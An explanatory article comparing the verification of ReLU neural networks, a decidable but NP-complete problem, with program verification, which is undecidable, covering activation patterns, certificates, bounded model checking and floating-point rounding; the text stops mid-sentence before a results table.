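# ReLU network verification and program verification: decidable but NP-hard versus undecidable

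## What is being checked, and what do "undecidable" and "NP-complete" mean?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network satisfies a stated rule on every input in some region, or finding an input that breaks the rule. Program verification does the same for ordinary software and is the older field. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer.

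Program verification is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can settle every question about what programs do, however long it runs. An algorithm can settle every question of the standard form about networks made of ReLUs, a simple and very common kind of unit. But that problem is *NP-complete*, and most complexity theorists expect that no algorithm can be fast on all instances of such a problem. Both terms describe the worst case over infinitely many instances, so neither implies that a particular program or network is hard to verify.

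### ReLU networks and the rules they have to obey

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is called active when z is positive and it outputs z unchanged, and inactive when z is negative and it outputs zero. The output layer usually omits the activation function. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, assumes all weights are rational, which matters because an algorithm has to read them in finite time.

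Bollig gives a small example network with two inputs and three ReLUs, which compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2). The output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is always x2, so the network computes max(0, x1 − x2) + x2, which is the larger of the two inputs.

Bollig then keeps the same layout and changes the weights:

- h1 = max(0, 0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)
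- h2 = max(0, −0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2)
- h3 = max(0, 1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)
- y = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07

What this one does is much less obvious. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so a tester might conclude that it also computes the maximum, to within a couple of percent. But on (10, 0) it gives 10.853, which is off by more than 8 percent. The tester could not have predicted this error from the first three results, and with real-valued inputs there are always infinitely many points left to try.

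Proving something about every input requires a specification, which is a mathematical statement of the rule. Nobody can write down the full rule for most things people want from networks. Albarghouthi points out that correctly recognising a cat has no mathematical definition, which is why people train a network to do it. People can, however, write down narrower properties. The standard ones are linear, with one set of linear inequalities describing a region of inputs and another describing a region of outputs.

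The basic problem, called the *reachability query*, is to decide whether a network N maps some input x in a given input region to an output N(x) in a given output region. Such an input is a *witness*. The output region normally contains the outputs that should never occur. In that case, a witness is a counterexample to safety, and if there is no witness, the network obeys the rule. For the small network above, y can reach 10.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and (10, 0) is a witness.

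A more serious example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked an early prototype of it. The system's developers had first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, then replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for four kinds of turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

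One rule is that the advice must never be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. Upper and lower limits on the distance and the angles define the input region. Four inequalities define the unsafe output region by putting the score for "clear of conflict" at or below each of the other four scores. A witness would be a specific encounter in which the system advises the aircraft to carry on towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues checked two rules of this kind, for intruders directly ahead, on 42 networks each, and proved that no witness exists in any of them. Their solver found a counterexample to a different rule, about which advice may follow a "weak left" turn, in the one network they checked it on. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which have the same weakness as the three test points above.

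Robustness, the most studied property, also fits the format. A network is robust at an input x if changing each coordinate of x by at most some δ never changes the label the network gives. The inputs allowed by this definition form a box, and a verifier runs one query for each alternative label.

### What no algorithm can do for programs

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program ever halts. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) uses the version in which a program M is given its own description as input. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every M. If one could, we could write a program D that reads a description of M, uses the algorithm to decide whether M halts on that description, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own description, D would halt if and only if it loops forever. This is a contradiction, so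 the algorithm cannot exist.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the halting result. It states that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property of behaviour depends only on which inputs the program halts on and what it then outputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

To prove this, suppose an algorithm A decides such a property. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, which A also decides.) Some other program Q has the property. Now take any program M and write a new program T that, on input x, runs M on M's own description, discards the result, and then runs Q on x. If M halts on its own description, T behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If M does not halt, T loops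 forever on every input and lacks the property. Running A on the text of T would therefore determine whether M halts on its own description. No algorithm can do that for every M, so A does not exist.

The theorem applies to the aircraft rule when an arbitrary program that reads the same five numbers replaces the network, because "never outputs 'clear of conflict' for a close intruder straight ahead" is then a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour.

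The theorem rules out a single algorithm that always stops, is always right, and takes any program as input. If any one of these requirements is dropped, the theorem no longer applies. Particular programs can still be proved correct, as Turing's factorial routine was. A single yes-or-no question about a single program is trivially decidable, because one of the two algorithms "print yes" and "print no" is correct. The theorem also does not cover restricted classes of program. Its proof needs the class to contain T, which runs M for however long M takes, and a ReLU network cannot do this because it stops after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Finally, the theorem applies only to questions about a program's overall behaviour. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input is decidable, since one can run it and count.

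The remaining option is to let the verifier return "unknown". A *sound* verifier never reports that an unsafe system is safe. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always returns "safe" or "unsafe", and it should back each "unsafe" with a counterexample that anyone can run. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound. By Rice's theorem, no verifier for arbitrary programs can be both sound and complete, so practical tools for software give up one of these properties or accept fewer programs. A verifier for ReLU networks can have both. Albarghouthi divides the methods for networks into constraint-based ones, which the literature also calls complete, and abstraction-based ones, which it calls approximate.

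These are properties of the algorithm on paper. In practice, it may need more time than is available. The solver of Katz and colleagues timed out on one of their ten aircraft rules, and on four of the 45 networks for another. Their implementation also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. They monitored and corrected for the accumulated error, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness.

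### P, NP and the two sides of a query

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers under addition, is decidable, but Cook cites a proof by Fischer and Rabin that any algorithm for deciding statements of length n needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. So we also need to ask how the solving time grows with the length of the input.

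*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most n^k + k steps on every input of length n, for some fixed k. Complexity theorists use P to approximate the class of problems that are feasible to solve. The approximation is imperfect, since a program that needs n^100 steps is useless even for n = 10, but it has worked well for natural problems. Linear programming, which asks whether a system of linear inequalities over real variables has a solution, is in P.

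*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof, called a certificate, that the answer is yes. An instance has a certificate that passes the check, of length at most polynomial in the instance's size, exactly when its answer is yes. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

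Yes-answers to the halting problem can also be checked. The certificate is the number of steps after which M stops, and the check is to run M for that many steps. This number can be arbitrarily large, whereas the certificates for a problem in NP are limited in size. An algorithm can therefore try every possible certificate for an NP problem and then stop, so every problem in NP is decidable, although trying them all takes exponential time.

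The standard example is *3-SAT*. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Cook's example has four clauses:

(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false satisfies all four. This is quick to check, but finding such a choice among the 2^n possibilities for n variables is hard.

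A *polynomial reduction* from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem then gives a fast algorithm for the first. The proof of Rice's theorem also used a reduction, but without the time limit, to turn a question about M into a question about T. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete by showing how to write the whole computation of a certificate checker as one logical formula. Because reductions can be chained, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard.

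Reachability for ReLU networks is in NP because a witness can serve as the certificate, and we can check it by running it through the network and looking at the output. The witness doesn't need too many digits, because fixing which ReLUs are active reduces the problem to a linear program, and if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is also NP-hard.

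Proving safety is the same query with yes and no exchanged. The question "is this network safe on the whole region?" is in *coNP*, the class of problems whose no-answers have short certificates, because a single counterexample establishes a no. A yes is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so no individual input can establish it. In the small network, for example, y cannot reach 11 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, but showing this requires going through the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Only three combinations matter here, and y reaches at most about 10.85, 10.01 and 10.04 in them. A network with 300 ReLUs could in principle have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

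Reachability is NP-complete, so safety is *coNP-complete*, and every problem in coNP reduces to it. Researchers widely conjecture that NP and coNP differ. If so, then in any proof system whose proofs a computer can check in polynomial time, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, which is a stronger claim than that short proofs are hard to find.

### Does NP-complete have to mean slow?

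Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it lacks a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP. If the two classes were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer every reachability query, and swapping its yes and no answers would answer every safety question.

Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks this as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. He believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, but Computational Complexity explains that this result does not carry over to P versus NP.

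A related assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis* from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Many papers used it to argue that known algorithms were close to the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is exponential in n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial, so the result does not settle P versus NP. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, which is a weaker hypothesis. The refutation also does not give verifiers a faster tool. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential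 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the new type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, at least in the paper's simplified cost model.

An answer to P versus NP might also matter less than expected to someone verifying a network. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and that solvers could do well on the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP. The aircraft networks provide a little evidence for the second possibility. Katz and colleagues found that after their solver had fixed about 10 percent of the ReLUs as active or inactive, the computed bounds often determined the rest.

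## Why can every question about a ReLU network be decided?

A ReLU network accepts infinitely many inputs, but each of its ReLUs is either active or inactive. A network with k ReLUs therefore has at most 2^k *activation patterns* (combinations of active and inactive ReLUs). The network applies the same linear function to all inputs with the same pattern, so one linear program can answer a reachability query for all of them. Since the number of patterns is finite, an algorithm can check them one at a time and eventually finish.

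In ordinary programs, reachability is difficult because of how long the path to a bad state can be. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that a network's layers fix this length in advance, so the difficulty must come from the continuous range of values instead. Activation patterns divide that range into finitely many pieces.

### Checking one activation pattern at a time

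Let z_i be the weighted sum plus constant that enters ReLU number i, and let h_i be the ReLU's output. The procedure for a reachability query is:

1. Choose an activation pattern.
2. For each ReLU that is active in the pattern, write down the equation h_i = z_i and the inequality z_i ≥ 0. For each inactive ReLU, write down h_i = 0 and z_i ≤ 0.
3. Add the equations of the output layer and the inequalities for the input and output regions.
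4. Solve the resulting linear program. If it has a solution, stop and answer yes. The input values in the solution are a witness.
5. If it has no solution, go on to the next pattern. If no pattern is left, answer no.

The same approach works for networks with many layers, because the outputs h_i of one layer are variables in the equations for the next. The active and inactive versions both allow z_i to be exactly zero, but this causes no problem because both then give an output of zero.

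This procedure always answers correctly. If it answers "yes", it has found a solution in which each h_i equals max(0, z_i), so the solution is a real run of the network. It answers "no" only when no witness exists, because running the network on a witness would give values that solve the linear program for that run's pattern of active ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their method is complete. In the proof, they split every ReLU into its two cases and run the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, on each combination of cases. A suitable rule for choosing the simplex steps guarantees that each run stops. In practice, their solver splits a ReLU only when it has to.

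### Three inputs, six ReLUs, 64 patterns

Consider the network

g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|

with all three inputs between 0 and 1. This is a ReLU network because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so two ReLUs can compute each absolute value. Suppose the rule is that g must be at most 2.5. Each absolute value can reach 1, so it isn't obvious whether the sum can break the rule. The reachability query asks whether some input gives g ≥ 2.5, and if the answer is no, the rule holds.

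Six ReLUs have 2^6 = 64 patterns. Take the pattern in which ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x1 − x3) are active and the other three are inactive. The inequalities from step 2 then amount to x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3, and the network computes

g = (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x3) + (x1 − x3) = 2(x1 − x3).

The linear program requires 2(x1 − x3) ≥ 2.5. But x1 is at most 1 and x3 is at least 0, so 2(x1 − x3) is at most 2 and the program has no solution. Every linear program without a solution can be refuted this way, by adding suitable multiples of its constraints to get a contradiction.

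Three inputs have six possible orderings, and each ordering has a pattern like this one. In all six, g is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs, so g never reaches 2.5.

The other 58 patterns add nothing new because the inputs that fit them form flat pieces without volume on the boundaries of the six main regions. In two of these patterns, one ReLU of each pair is active, but the inequalities form a cycle, such as x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 ≥ x1. All three inputs must then be equal, so g = 0. In the remaining 56, both ReLUs of some pair are active or both are inactive. For the pair ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), either case requires x1 = x2.

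The procedure can't determine this in advance, so it solves all 64 linear programs. It can't skip the 58 patterns as impossible to fit, because an input with x1 = x2 = x3 fits every pattern.

Linear programming can also maximise g within each pattern instead of comparing it with 2.5. The largest of the 64 results is 2, so the network's maximum is 2, reached at (1, 0, 0), for example. The rule "at most 2.5" therefore holds, while "at most 1.9" would fail, with (1, 0, 0) as a counterexample.

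Each additional ReLU doubles the number of patterns. At a thousand linear programs per second, checking a safe network with 20 ReLUs would take about 17 minutes, and checking one with 40 would take about 35 years. Katz and colleagues observed this growth when they used general-purpose solvers to enumerate the cases. According to their paper, earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

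The number of ReLUs, rather than the overall size of the network, is what makes the procedure slow. Sälzer and Lange note that if we limit the number of ReLUs to a constant, the procedure runs in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With no ReLUs, a single linear program is enough.

Nobody has proved that a general method must take exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several other problems for which the exponential time hypothesis once supported such a claim, but the hypothesis has been refuted, so it can't support one here. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up network verification, because we would have to write the query as a logical formula with variables for the digits of the numbers involved, which takes far more than k variables.

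### Which certificate puts the problem in NP?

Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every yes-answer, and Katz and colleagues use the witness as that certificate. A witness with few digits can be checked quickly, but their proof doesn't limit the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange identified this gap and add that a later, extended version of Katz and colleagues' paper did not close it.

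Their own proof uses the activation pattern as the certificate. A pattern for k ReLUs is k bits long. The checker builds the pattern's linear program, which is proportional in size to the query, and solves it in polynomial time. Some pattern passes this check exactly when a witness exists, so the problem is in NP.

Sälzer and Lange prove this for every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, not only for ReLU. The certificate then specifies which piece each unit uses. If the function jumps between two pieces, the boundary point belongs to only one of them, so some of the inequalities must be strict. An ordinary linear program doesn't allow strict inequalities, so they add a variable to each strict inequality and check whether the program has a solution in which these variables are negative.

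The missing limit on digits follows from a standard fact about linear programs. If a query has a witness, the linear program for the witness's pattern has a solution. When the input region is bounded, as it usually is, the solutions form a shape with corners, and each corner solves a system of N linear equations in N unknowns. By Cramer's rule, every coordinate of a corner is a quotient of two determinants. If the coefficients are whole numbers of at most b bits, each determinant has at most about N(b + log2 N) bits. The corner is therefore a witness with polynomially many digits. The same limit holds for unbounded regions.

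For example, suppose we ask whether the three-input network can reach 1.5. The input (π/4, 0, 0) is a witness, because g is about 1.57 there, but nobody can write out all the digits of π/4. The linear program also has a corner at (3/4, 0, 0), where g is exactly 1.5, and that witness is easy to write down.

So the certificate that Katz and colleagues chose works, and each certificate can be turned into the other in polynomial time. Running the network on a witness gives the pattern, and solving the linear program for the pattern gives a witness. The proof with patterns is more informative because it shows that the hard part is making k yes-or-no choices correctly, after which the real numbers can be found in polynomial time.

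Sälzer and Lange also discuss a proof using *mixed-integer linear programs*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, the proof adds a variable s that is 0 or 1 and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M(1 − s) and h − z ≤ M·s, where M is a large constant. Setting s = 0 forces h = z, and s = 1 forces h = 0. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete. However, M must be at least as large as any value that z or −z can take. M = 1 is enough for the three-input network, but in general such a constant is only guaranteed to exist if the input region limits every input. The proof with patterns doesn't need this assumption.

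### Why the missing limit mattered

Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt that the problem is NP-complete. But the original argument is flawed because it would apply equally well to networks for which it is wrong.

Suppose a network has one layer of units that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Running an input through it is still fast. But if the query is whether some x satisfies x² = 2, the only witnesses are √2 and −√2, and neither has a finite decimal or binary expansion. An algorithm that tried all inputs with finitely many digits would never find one. For this reason, Sälzer and Lange say that without a limit on the number of digits, the original argument doesn't even show that an algorithm could eventually confirm every yes-answer.

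Witnesses can also be finite but far too long. For example, a network could have inputs x1, ..., xn and outputs x2 − x1², x3 − x2², and so on up to xn − x(n−1)². If x1 must be 2 and every output must be zero, each later input is the square of the one before, so the only witness has xn = 2^(2^(n−1)). With 41 inputs, the last number has more than a trillion binary digits. The network's description is short and the check is fast relative to the length of the witness, but that length is exponential in n.

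A ReLU network can't behave like this, because it only multiplies its values by fixed weights and never by each other.

### Does a faster algorithm for linear programming help?

Both the enumeration and the NP proof rely on linear programming. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports that OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for it on 24 November 2026. The number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the coefficients have. The result does not affect decidability or membership in NP. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that linear programming takes polynomial time when the digits count towards the size of the problem.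 The NP proof needs only this polynomial bound. The enumeration still has to solve up to 2^k linear programs.

The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method that Katz and colleagues build on. The textbook version of this method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region of solutions. The disproof shows that in some regions, even the shortest such path between two corners takes more than polynomially many steps. Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest region in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real implementations of the simplex method don't follow the textbook version.

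### Questions with "for all" and "there is"

Bollig treats a much larger class of questions about networks than reachability queries, using *linear real arithmetic*, a logical language for statements about real numbers. Its formulas combine linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". The inequalities can include sums of variables multiplied by fixed rational numbers, but not products of variables.

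The language can describe any ReLU network exactly. For a single unit, the formula is

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z).

If we join these formulas for all units with "and" and put "there is" in front of the intermediate values, we get a formula that is true exactly when the network maps x to y. Its length is polynomial in the size of the network. An algorithm that decides linear real arithmetic can therefore decide any question about ReLU networks that can be expressed in that language. This is the sense in which "every question" is decidable. Bollig's examples include whether two networks give the same label on every input in a region (if so, the smaller one could safely replace the larger), whether a loan decision can change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes, and whether every possible output has some input that produces it. The last is not a reachability query,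 because it combines "for all" with "there is".

Bollig's proof that linear real arithmetic is decidable follows an approach that goes back to the logician Julius Richard Büchi. Bollig writes each real number in binary, as a sign followed by an infinite string of digits containing a point, and writes several numbers as parallel rows with their points aligned. A *Büchi automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads such an infinite string column by column and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often.

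Small automata can check whether two rows represent the same number, whether one number is at most another, and whether one row is the sum of two others. Multiplication by a fixed rational number reduces to repeated addition. Some numbers have two binary expansions. For example, 110.1000... and 110.0111... both represent 6.5. Because of this, Bollig's first automaton for addition rejects some correct sums, such as 0.111... + 0.111... = 10.000..., which is 1 + 1 = 2. Computing the sum in an extra row and using the equality automaton to compare that row with the proposed answer fixes the problem.

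The rest of the construction follows the structure of the formula. For "or", one builds an automaton that accepts whatever either of two automata accepts. For "not", the new automaton accepts exactly the valid strings that the old one rejects. For "there is an x", one deletes the row for x, so that the new automaton accepts the remaining rows if some choice of x would have worked. "For all" needs no separate construction, since "for all x, A" means the same as "there is no x for which A fails". After these steps have handled every variable, the formula is true exactly when the final automaton accepts at least one string, which an algorithm can check in time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

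The automata can become very large, because deleting a row and then applying "not" may increase the size exponentially, and a formula can require this many times. However, Bollig cites Felix Klaedtke's result that, for a more restricted type of automaton, the smallest one for a formula of linear real arithmetic is at most doubly exponential in size. Formulas that use only "there is" and apply "not" only to single inequalities and network equations are much easier to decide, and the problem for them is NP-complete. Reachability queries belong to this group.

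Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers remains decidable even if formulas may multiply variables together. It is therefore still decidable whether a ReLU network satisfies a rule about all inputs within a certain straight-line distance of a given point, although that region is round and linear inequalities can't describe it. The theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, however, is undecidable, a result Bollig credits to Kurt Gödel.

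## Is verifying a network the same as checking a program without loops?

In theory, verifying a ReLU network is the same as checking a program without loops. A ReLU is an if-statement, so a ReLU network can be written as a program that runs from top to bottom and stops. A standard method for checking software turns such a program into a formula, and for a network this is essentially the formula from the previous section. In practice, though, computers round numbers, and software verifiers have so far done badly on network code.

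### Turning a program into a formula

*Bounded model checking* examines every execution of a program up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, date the method to 1999. Clarke, Kroening and Lerda, in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* (2004), explain how their tool CBMC applies it to the language C:

1. Replace each loop with n copies of its body, and put each copy inside an if-statement with the loop's condition. This is called unwinding the loop.
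2. Replace each function call with the code of the function, and unwind recursion in the same way as loops.
3. Give every assignment a fresh variable, so that no variable ever changes its value. Where two branches meet, add a variable that takes its value from the branch that ran.
4. Join the resulting equations with "and", add the negation of the assertion (the rule that the program should obey), and pass the formula to a solver.

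In their example, a program adds y to x. If the result is not 1, it sets x to 2, and otherwise it adds 1 to x. The assertion is that x is then at most 3. The translation gives

- x1 = x0 + y0
- x2 = 2
- x3 = x1 + 1
- x4 = x2 if x1 ≠ 1, and x4 = x3 otherwise
- x4 > 3 (the negated assertion)

No values satisfy all five lines, because x4 is 2 in both cases, so the assertion holds. A solution would be a counterexample that includes every intermediate value.

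CBMC normally uses a *SAT solver*, a program that finds true/false values that satisfy a logical formula or establishes that none exist. CBMC therefore has to represent each number by its bits and each addition by the logic of an adding circuit. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also accepts statements about numbers. In the common design that Katz and colleagues describe, a SAT solver treats each inequality as a true/false variable and chooses which ones should hold. A second solver, such as the simplex method, then checks whether the chosen inequalities can all be true together. ESBMC, which grew out of the same code as CBMC, has used SMT solvers since its first publication in 2009.

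### How many iterations are enough?

Unwinding a loop n times misses any error that first occurs in iteration n + 1. CBMC can detect that n is too small by placing an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy of the loop body. The assertion fails if the loop's condition is still true at that point. If any execution violates the assertion, the user has to increase n. If none does, the bounded check has covered the whole program.

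Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, demonstrate this on a binary search through 16 entries. Each iteration at least halves the remaining range, so the loop runs at most five times. CBMC also counts the final test of the loop's condition, so the unwinding assertion holds for a bound of 6 and fails for anything lower. Their other example is a program that repeatedly takes and releases a lock, where the input determines the number of iterations. CBMC finds no error with a bound of 1 but finds one with a bound of 2. For loops like this, they recommend the tool only for finding bugs.

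A depth that is enough for a complete answer is called a *completeness threshold*. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines it as a number k such that if the property holds on all paths up to length k, it holds on all paths. For a system with finitely many states and a simple safety rule, the diameter is such a number. The diameter is the greatest number of steps the system needs to get from one state to another by the shortest route, so a search to that depth covers every state the system can reach.

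For any given program, every safety rule has a completeness threshold. If the program can break the rule, the length of its shortest violation is a threshold, and if it can't, any number is. But no algorithm can compute a threshold for every program, since a bounded check to that depth would then decide questions that Turing and Rice showed to be undecidable. A real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite diameter, but this rarely helps because there are so many possible states. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them, or about 10^2466.

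### The three-input network as a program

The network from the previous section, g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|, has six ReLUs. As a program, it looks like this:

```
assume x1, x2 and x3 are between 0 and 1
h1 = x1 - x2;   if (h1 < 0) h1 = 0;
h2 = x2 - x1;   if (h2 < 0) h2 = 0;
h3 = x2 - x3;   if (h3 < 0) h3 = 0;
h4 = x3 - x2;   if (h4 < 0) h4 = 0;
h5 = x1 - x3;   if (h5 < 0) h5 = 0;
h6 = x3 - x1;   if (h6 < 0) h6 = 0;
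g = h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 + h5 + h6;
assert g <= 2.5
```

The first of the six middle lines assigns to h1 twice, so the translation needs a second variable, z1. It produces z1 = x1 − x2 and

(z1 < 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1).

The other five lines work the same way. Together, these lines, the limits on the inputs, the sum for g and the negated assertion g > 2.5 form the same reachability query as before. The program has no loops to unwind, so the bounded check is already complete, and a solver that handles real numbers will report that the formula has no solution.

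The solver doesn't have to check all 64 combinations of branches one at a time. Suppose it tries z1 ≥ 0, z3 ≥ 0 and z5 < 0, which means x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≥ x3 and x1 < x3. These can't all be true, so the solver can record the conflict and rule out all eight combinations that contain it. Only 13 of the 64 combinations are possible, because the path through the program depends only on how the three inputs are ordered, and there are 13 possible orders, including ties.

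Network code often contains loops, because programmers use them to multiply matrices. But the layer sizes fix the number of iterations before the program starts, so a tool can unwind these loops completely, and the unwinding assertions then hold.

### Branches as a certificate

The proof that reachability for networks is in NP also works for the much larger class of programs that have no loops or recursion, use real-valued variables, and contain only linear assignments and conditions with rational coefficients. A list of the branches that a failing run takes is enough to show that the program's assertion can fail. As with an activation pattern, a checker can turn this list and the negated assertion into a linear program and solve it. The extra variables that Sälzer and Lange use for activation functions with jumps also handle strict conditions, such as z1 < 0.

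Deciding whether an assertion can fail is therefore in NP for these programs. It is also NP-hard, since these programs include the ReLU networks. 3-SAT also reduces to this problem more directly, through a program that reads n numbers, treats positive ones as true and the rest as false, evaluates the clauses with if-statements, and asserts that at least one clause is false. The assertion can fail exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. A ReLU network can't implement this program directly, because its output can't jump from "false" to "true" as an input passes zero.

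The size of a program has to mean its size after unwinding loops and replacing each function call with the function's code. Otherwise a very short program could take far too long to follow. A loop with a billion iterations can fit on one line, and in a chain of 31 functions where each calls the next twice, the last function runs more than a billion times. Fully connected networks don't have this problem, because they use each weight only once per run.

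When a program's arithmetic is linear, verification is decidable if the code has no unbounded loops. This covers networks and a lot of handwritten code, but a network that runs inside an unbounded loop loses the guarantee. If a program can multiply unbounded whole numbers, checking even a single assertion without any loop can be undecidable, because no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

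### What still differs

Running a network evaluates every ReLU, while running a program often skips most of its if-statements. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 activation patterns, but a decision tree with 300 if-statements has only 301 paths, because each if-statement after the first is inside a branch of an earlier one. We could check every path in the tree with 301 linear programs. Verification is NP-complete in the worst case for both networks and loop-free programs, but the worst case requires many if-statements one after another, a structure that networks always have.

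Networks are also continuous, so if a network's output exceeds a limit at some input, it exceeds that limit at all sufficiently close inputs too. A program can fail at a single point, such as when a branch runs only if x equals 0.37, and random tests would almost never find that error. Networks are therefore slightly easier to test, although the region of bad inputs can still be extremely small.

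The largest practical difference is in how numbers are represented. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a C function that computes the absolute value of a signed 32-bit integer by negating negative inputs. CBMC reports an overflow for the input −2147483648, because 2147483648 does not fit into a signed 32-bit integer. The function would be correct for real numbers.

Networks usually run on floating-point numbers, where rounding makes the order of operations matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes out as 0 in double precision when calculated from left to right, but as 1 when the subtraction is done first. The paper argues that a proof about the network with exact real numbers verifies the wrong version, since people deploy the rounded one.

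Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that rounding can make an increasing function decrease. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), increases everywhere on the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

They also give a little evidence of how often this matters. They translated networks from a competition for network verifiers into C and reran the counterexamples those tools had found for 208 properties. For two of the properties, about 1 percent, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. They had no comparable way to check whether rounding had made any of the supposedly safe networks unsafe.

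Fixed-size numbers make the problem finite. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and Manino and colleagues tried all of them to determine the correct answers for some single-input functions. The five inputs of an aircraft network would have 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48, which is too many to try.

### Software verifiers on network code

If a network is just a program without unbounded loops, an ordinary software verifier should be able to check it, including the rounding. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running six leading verifiers on 607 properties of mathematical functions, activation functions and 32 small networks, all written in C. Each verifier had up to 900 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory per task. All six gave many wrong answers relative to the number of correct ones. About half of the "unknown" results were timeouts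 on the larger networks.

The 2025 paper expands this to 912 tasks, of which 450 are safe and 462 unsafe. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were mostly known in advance from the way the tasks were built, from exhaustive testing or from counterexamples that still worked. Eight verifiers, in their 2024 competition versions, had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes per task:

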